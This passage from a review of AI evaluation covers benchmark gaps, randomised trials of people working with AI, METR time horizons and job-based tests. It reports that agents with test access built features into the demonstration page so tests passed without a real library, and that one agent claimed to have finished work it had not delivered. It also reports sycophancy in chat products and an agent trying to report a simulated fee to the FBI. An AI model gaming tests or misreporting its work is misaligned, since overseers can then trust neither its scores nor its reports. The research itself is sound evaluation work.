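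When the researchers rebuilt the ten programs with a different model and allowed each case 25 minutes instead of ten, the gap remained, with an average of 70.3 on the samples and 31.5 on the hidden cases. In a small experiment on two tasks, providing two samples instead of none raised hidden scores by about 30 points, but providing four brought no further improvement. Scores also varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did one task three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5, so one run per model is weak evidence of which model is better.

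An AI judge that reviewed the programs without running them barely distinguished those that scored zero on the hidden cases from the rest. Excluding the weakest model, it gave the first group an average of 44.2 and the others 45.8. A human reviewer might have done better, but this result is a reason to combine review with tests instead of replacing one with the other.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) kept the task and the grader the same and changed whether the agent could run the tests while it worked. Agents had to rebuild an interactive data table for web pages in a different programming framework, as a library that other programmers could reuse. The grader ran 222 tests on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. Agents could see which tests failed, but not the test code.

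In the six runs without access, the agents built real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222 tests; in the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and passed 161. But in seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the agent had put at least one major feature directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was either unused or missing. One agent delivered no library but still reported that it had finished the work. The researchers confirmed the problem by disabling the unused library code, which left the scores unchanged.

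Access to the tests did make the tables work better, and in four runs the agent got a perfect score and built a library that the page really used. But seven other runs got the same score without producing such a library, so the score could no longer distinguish the two groups. The seven were five of GPT-5.5's six runs with access and two of Claude Opus 4.7's six, and both Claude runs had looser instructions. The study used one task and three runs per model in each condition, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in general. Stronger models have come out since both experiments. They may follow the full request more reliably, but they may also be better at finding whatever the tests leave unchecked.

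### The same questions in a chat window

Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared API and chatbot scores using the same questions and grader, changing only the route to the model. Between March and May 2026, their program sent each question five times to both the API and the chat website, within seconds of each other. It used new accounts and a fresh browser for each trial, with memory turned off. It also turned off tools such as web search, except in Gemini, where it had to ask the model not to search.

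All seven systems did worse on average in the chat window than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points. Some individual differences were much larger. On the sycophancy test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the poster in both versions of a dispute 28.4 points more often in the chat window. A safety tester who used only the API would have badly underestimated the product's sycophancy. Chat answers were also slightly less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

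The order of the systems often changed too. The API and chat rankings correlated at 0.52 on average. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was only 0.11. On another knowledge test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. Systems that are nearly tied can swap places by chance, so the low average doesn't mean API rankings are useless. A buyer can probably trust a large lead but not a lead of a point or two.

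Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. Companies put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before what a user types, and some of these prompts are public. Adding them made the API answers about as inconsistent as the chat answers, but hardly changed the difference in accuracy between chat and API. For the five systems with available prompts, the average size of that difference, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing how randomly the model chose its words made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing how long it could reason mattered in only one of the combinations they tried.

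The cause therefore seems to be something outsiders can't control, such as how a company routes requests or which version of the model its website runs. The study can't separate these possible causes. It also used standard benchmark questions, and the differences might be larger or smaller in longer, more natural conversations. Companies change their products often, so the exact figures may already be out of date, but the researchers have released their program so others can repeat the comparison.

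## Randomised trials of people working with AI

Randomised trials directly measure whether people do better with an AI system than without it. Regrading the system's answers can show that a benchmark score was too high, but not whether the system helps people. In a trial, researchers use chance, such as a coin flip, to decide which people or tasks get AI, then compare the results. The two groups should be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from access to the AI.

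A benchmark can't measure how much a model helps people because it has no comparison group. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of medical questions correctly. People who get 92% right by themselves have little to gain from it. People who get 30% right might rise to 85% with its help, or stay at 30% because they don't know what to ask, and the model's benchmark score would be the same in each case.

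Trials normally analyse people in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they had access to AI and ignored it. The measured effect of access is therefore smaller than the effect of use. Moving the non-users to the group without AI would bias the comparison, because they may be more confident than users or in more of a hurry. The effect of access is still useful to an organisation considering the tool, since some of its staff will ignore it too.

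### Developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a widely cited trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. The participants were 16 software developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

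The researchers measured the change in working time as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

Across 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also predicted a cut, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

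Most earlier studies had found that AI helped. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that in field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant. But a developer with AI might split the same job into more tasks, which would raise the count without more work being done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before random assignment. In a laboratory experiment, developers wrote a small web server 56% faster with AI, but they could see the tests the server had to pass, and models had probably trained on many similar programs.

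Both sets of results may be right. The field experiments found the largest gains among less experienced developers, while METR's developers were experts working on code they knew well, in projects with strict standards. METR's code-review study, which used tasks from this trial, also found that AI-written code could pass its tests and still need more work. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five and against six. They warned against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models.

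### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but decided the following February that it couldn't trust the results. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to more developers declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial still collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had also been in the first.

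| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time, although METR (2026) confusingly calls the figure for returning developers "a speedup of -18%", which taken literally would be a slowdown. Someone who needs 18% less time per task can finish about 22% more tasks in the same time (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22). But both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, criticises online posts that presented the update as evidence of an 18% productivity boost.

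The estimates probably understate how much AI helps, because developers still chose which tasks to submit. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held some back to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Holding back even a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of those four, AI saves only about 7% of the time on the seven tasks in the trial.

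Other problems made the data harder to interpret. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as only very weak evidence of how much.

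This kind of bias gets worse as a tool becomes more popular, and it is hard to avoid. METR could assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would give them less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might then refuse to join. METR could also give everyone the same tasks, but it would then no longer be studying developers' own work. Asking developers how much time AI saves them is a poor substitute for a trial, since those in the first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

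Some researchers instead estimate AI's effect from workers' output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that a line of code was still worth as much as before, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. The assumption is doubtful because AI systems often write more lines than a job needs, and the data also lacked a comparison group. Even so, if the estimate is roughly right, the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to how AI affected work at Anthropic a year later.

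### Members of the public with medical questions

An Oxford-led trial compared a model alone, people using the model, and people without it. Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. Nearly 1,300 people took part online, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and participants had to say what the problem might be and what to do, for instance see a GP or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or any other method they liked, which for most was a search engine.

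Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that three models (GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3), when given the full scenarios by the researchers, identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action more than 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. The control group, who had no chatbot, identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than the chatbot users. The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

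A buyer who looked only at the 95% figure would have expected a large benefit, but there was none. The researchers had given the models every detail at once, whereas participants tended to reveal details gradually and often didn't know which ones mattered. The drop from 95% to 35% therefore doesn't mean that the models became less knowledgeable. The models also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and some participants rejected a correct diagnosis.

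Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model told them to get urgent help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, which could be fatal for someone with a bleed. The difference in wording mattered because sudden onset is an important warning sign of such a bleed. A doctor would probably have asked how quickly the headache began. A benchmark question that already states this doesn't test whether the model would ask.

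The participants were not ill, so they may have taken less care than someone worried about a real headache. They also worked from a description instead of their own symptoms. These differences affected both groups, so they don't explain why the chatbots failed to help, but they make the exact percentages uncertain. The models date from late 2024, and later ones may be better at getting missing information from users.

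A trial in Google's health app suggests that how a chatbot conducts a conversation matters even when the underlying model stays the same. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American adults to one of two chatbots before a doctor's appointment. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had only minimal instructions, while the other had to ask about the person's situation, explain what the visit might involve and suggest questions for the doctor. Among survey respondents, 73.8% of those who used the structured chatbot felt prepared afterwards, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones.

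This trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that either chatbot was better than writing a list on paper. The researchers randomised 5,960 people but analysed only 802, mainly because most never started a conversation or didn't discuss their health, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Among those who started a conversation, half of the structured group remained in the analysis but only 42% of the plain group (135 of 321), so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

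Patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two sets of ratings measure different aspects of quality. The lack of correlation is also a reason not to use either set as a stand-in for what happens at the appointment, as with the ratings of daily functioning in neuropsychology.

### Doctors with AI help

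Trials with doctors have produced better results, at least when experts judge the doctors' written work. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the test results of 107 past patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google, and one without. Specialists in these diseases then compared the two assessments without knowing which had been written with AMIE's help.

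The evaluators preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of the patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments (14 patients) and 24.3% of the unassisted ones (26 patients). Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably made up something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. They also thought it had saved them time in about half the cases, but such impressions can be far from accurate, as they were for the developers in METR's study.

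AMIE started from the patient's test reports, whereas the chatbots in the Oxford trial depended on a layperson's description of the problem. AMIE's user was also a cardiologist, who could challenge a mistake. In one case AMIE described a heart abnormality that wasn't in the scan report, and corrected itself when the cardiologist asked about it. The AMIE trial used old records, however, so it couldn't show whether any patient would have done better.

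Even doctors don't take all the good advice they get. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American generalist physicians write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician did six cases in random order: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. An automatic grader compared the plans with experts' ratings of thousands of possible actions, and gave more weight to errors that could do more harm.

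Physicians with access to AI scored higher than they did without it, but below many AI systems working alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it, and they often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had adopted all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice. The benchmark score of the model alone therefore overstated the care patients would get from a doctor with access to it, though the doctors' knowledge could have added something the model lacked.

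Part of the AI systems' lead may come from the scoring. The grader often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it. A doctor who writes "treat and follow up" may intend several actions that a model would spell out. Both the doctors and the AI systems were told to write complete plans, but busy doctors are used to writing short ones.

The advantage was larger when comparing physicians who used AI with those who didn't than when comparing the assigned groups. Using AI may not explain this larger advantage, because the physicians chose whether to open the chat, and those who did may have been more thorough anyway.

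### Better notes without clearly better health

*First, do NOHARM* and the cardiology trial both measured the quality of what doctors wrote. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which outcome to measure. Researchers can easily trace a change in a treatment plan to the AI, but what matters to patients is whether they recover or die, and that depends on many other things too. Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, show how much the choice of outcome can matter.

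The clinics use a tool called AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with comments. The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits. It reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who read the records. Patients did not report significantly different outcomes.

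Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed this with a larger test of whether patients got better, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a version of the tool based on GPT-4o. Researchers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

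| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Odds ratio, adjusted for clinician and clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% (102 of 4,693) | 2.0% (94 of 4,654) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the AI, so the adjusted result favours the AI while the raw percentages favour the other group. The adjustment matters because the trial randomised clinicians, not clinics, which left the groups unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients but only 401 of the other group's. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. But the benefit appears only after adjustment and even then isn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the AI helped.

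The tool did improve the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were significantly more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had AI (the odds were about 1.7 times as high for each). The patients' health didn't clearly improve, possibly because the clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care.

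Another explanation is that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. There was also little room for improvement. Most patients recover from common illnesses within two weeks regardless of what clinicians write in the notes, and Agweyu and colleagues describe the standard of care at these clinics as already relatively high.

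The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer. The model costs about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth having, but a trial would have to be very large to demonstrate it.

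### Novices in a biology laboratory

Written tests suggest that AI systems know a great deal about laboratory biology. By 2025 the best models were beating experts on tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which virologists helped to write. Companies and governments worry that such a model could help an untrained person do dangerous work, but a written test can't show whether it would.

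Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had eight weeks to learn and carry out a set of laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity, without staff guidance. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters turned off.

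Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. It also tended to get further through the tasks people didn't finish. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

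We can learn little from the main comparison because so few people finished. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, which was too high for both groups. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from these models, but not against a moderate one.

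The gap between this result and the written tests could have come from the people, the work or both. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice may not know which details are relevant or recognise a wrong answer. Laboratory work also takes manual skill that is easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices therefore do not always gain the most from AI. The field experiments with developers might suggest that they do, but even junior developers have been trained to program.

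Only one task had enough successes to test whether people who used AI more were more likely to succeed, and they were not. This is weak evidence that practice with AI wouldn't help, because people who are stuck may ask it more questions. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. METR's developers worked with AI for months and still overestimated how much it helped them.

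Hong and colleagues don't recommend using their figures as a worst-case estimate of the risk. Their participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, worked without expert help and had no specialised software.

### Time, cost and old models

Trials need many hours of people's time. Participants in the biology trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, more than 22,000 paid hours in total. METR's first trial was far smaller, but its developers still worked for nearly 500 hours. At $150 an hour, that cost about $74,000, not counting the time spent designing and analysing the trial. A tester can run a benchmark on a new model in a day or so, for a small fraction of that cost.

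The models also go out of date while the researchers are working.

| Trial | AI used | When the trial took place | When the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice (Oxford) | GPT-4o, Command R+, Llama 3 | Late 2024 | February 2026 |
| Developers (METR, first trial) | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February–June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Kenyan clinics | GPT-4o | April–July 2025 | June 2026 |
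| Laboratory biology | Leading models of mid-2025 | June–August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Preparing for a doctor's visit | Gemini 2.5 Flash | November 2025–May 2026 | October 2026 |

Participants in the biology trial got access to new models partway through, after OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August 2025. The Oxford researchers want developers to test medical chatbots on real users before release, much as drug companies test new medicines. If that testing took as long as the Oxford results took to appear, a company would be releasing a model more than a year old.

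Some parts of an old result may still hold when a new model comes out, but it's hard to know which. A better model might make fewer diagnostic mistakes but still miss a diagnosis because the user never mentions a stiff neck, or it might ask about the symptom. Researchers can find out only by running another trial, and METR's second attempt shows that people may no longer agree to be in the group without AI.

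Most of these trials also tested a single AI system or let people choose among several. Like the Oxford trial, they can show that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a benefit, but not whether a model with a higher score would have helped people more. Someone choosing between two models needs to know that. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to many models, and each added model would need its own group of participants.

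## Tests of long, open-ended work

Researchers can also give AI systems whole pieces of work, some of which would take a person days, and see what they deliver. This is cheaper than a randomised trial. These tests are the closest AI equivalent of the Six Element and Multiple Errands tests, because the system has to organise the work, keep track of it and decide when it is finished.

### METR's time horizon

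The best-known measure of this kind is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length is the time a human expert takes, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

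METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.) Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and checks suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

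chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a five-hour horizon would complete about 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks.

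These percentages are averages, and individual tasks vary a lot. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown very quickly. These estimates all come from the 228 tasks that METR used in early 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
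|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that by November 2026 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This progress has surprised even people who work on these measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), writing as a METR researcher, describes a forecast she had made shortly before, in January. Her median guess for the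 longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can score them, they don't involve other agents, and resources are seldom scarce. One mistake rarely ruins the work, and the environment changes little unless the agent acts on it. METR rated every task that takes a person at least a minute on 16 "messiness" factors based on differences like these. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks there is a strong case for treating this as METR's main result.

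The 30% figure is old and covers only models released up to early 2025. METR's original paper also found that models were improving at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, so messiness seemed to delay success more than prevent it. But even the messier half had only tasks that a program could score, so neither result helps much in judging how agents would do at work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

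### Disputed human times

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. Witkin calculates that METR had about three successful human attempts per task from its largest set, mostly by people its staff knew professionally. He objects that paying them by the hour rewarded slowness, although METR also paid bonuses for quick, successful work.

His strongest evidence comes from METR. On some issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders METR had hired. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

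If METR overstates how long every task takes humans by the same factor, it overstates the horizons by that factor too, but the doubling time stays the same. With a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach any given horizon about 10 months later than METR's graph shows if the factor is 5, and about 18 months later if it is 18. This delay matters much more for deciding what to delegate today than for forecasting the next decade.

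Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. If experts save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, the true growth is slower than it looks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, since an error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which might bias the doubling time.

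The time a task takes a human also doesn't increase evenly with its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A more basic problem with measuring the latest models is that METR had few tasks they couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable. Longer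 tasks are also expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and few good programmers could spare a month.

METR has tried running models in Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that many programmers use, and found that they made no significant difference. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* originally argued that METR was underestimating models by not using these scaffolds, but the article now includes a correction.

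### Work without an answer key

METR now holds that models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that this improvement is getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present this view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from November that adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI tests that METR's researchers could use. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for the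 best models a year earlier.

METR can't easily graph these results because there are few tasks and the ratings come from a small group of experts, who may disagree or change their standards. Its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five tasks (METR, 2026). Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models do worse on work assigned by its own employees than on METR's original tasks. OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

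In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by METR's trend are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's graph are badly misleading.

There is clearly a gap, but the estimate of 33 times is shaky. Naam inferred the METR horizons from a general index of benchmark scores because he lacked direct measurements. The two sets of human times may also not be comparable. If OpenAI's times are for staff who know the code, and METR's are for outsiders who take 5 to 18 times as long, that alone would reduce the gap to about two to seven times. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses.

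### Tests made from people's jobs

Several research groups have built tests from work that people are paid to do. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, with tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations, such as nursing and law. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money. Researchers at UC Berkeley released Agents' Last Exam in June 2026, and the OpenClaw Foundation, which maintains an open-source agent, released ShellBench that November.

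| Test | Source of the tasks | What the system gets | How the graders decide | Best score and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | A detailed request and reference files | Experts compare its work with a professional's, without knowing which is which | Equal or better 83% of the time (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' past projects | The client's brief and files | People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work | 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025) |
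| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' completed work in 55 fields | A computer with professional software | Fixed checks, with no partial credit | About 53% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) |
| ShellBench | Everyday office tasks | A short request and a cluttered workspace | The system must complete the whole task | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |

The first two tests give very different impressions of what AI could do in late 2025. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons that December, while the best agents were completing fewer than one in 25 Remote Labor Index projects. The gap is partly due to the type of work, since many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve video, 3D models or architectural drawings, and the average one took a person nearly 29 hours. The scoring standard also contributes, because a GDPval entry wins if an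 expert prefers it to one professional's work, even if a client would reject both. Newer models have probably improved on both scores.

Agents' Last Exam also shows that scores on one benchmark may be a poor predictor of scores on another. *Agentic AI Evaluation That Matches Real Work* (Trent, 2026) reports that a setup scoring around 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and 59% on SWE-Bench Pro scored only 25.2% on the exam's command-line part. The exam covers far more fields and has longer tasks.

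When the exam came out, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold had the highest overall score, 26.2%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). The 53% from August comes from a leaderboard that mixes difficulty levels, so it can't be directly compared with 26.2% to measure improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the exam among the newer model's state-of-the-art results, so the best score is probably higher now. Codex completed 8.6% of the hardest tasks at launch, and one attempt that used $630 of computing completed only 2.9%.

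ShellBench is useful because it has results for current models. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes tests of 13 models on its 100 tasks, in which the necessary information is scattered across emails, calendars, receipts and spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of the tasks, although it scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 61.4% for about a sixth of the cost per run.

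A company can also test models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities. Another employer might have easier tasks or lower standards, so the result applies mostly to Epoch AI.

All of these tests look more like a job than a multiple-choice exam does, but, as with the Modified Six Elements Test, that alone doesn't make them better at predicting job performance. A buyer can't tell from ShellBench scores alone whether the systems that do best on the test also do best in offices.

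### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending-Bench, published in February 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tests sustained effort for longer than any of these tasks. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Each job is easy, like the errands in Shallice and Burgess's test, but a run can involve more than 20 million tokens (pieces of words), far more than the models could take in at once.

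Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of about $2,200 in money and stock. A human who played once finished with $844. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee, so Claude tried to report the charges to the FBI as a financial crime.

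In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, while people did the physical work. Staff used Slack, a workplace chat service, to request products and haggle over prices. The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. At one point it told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

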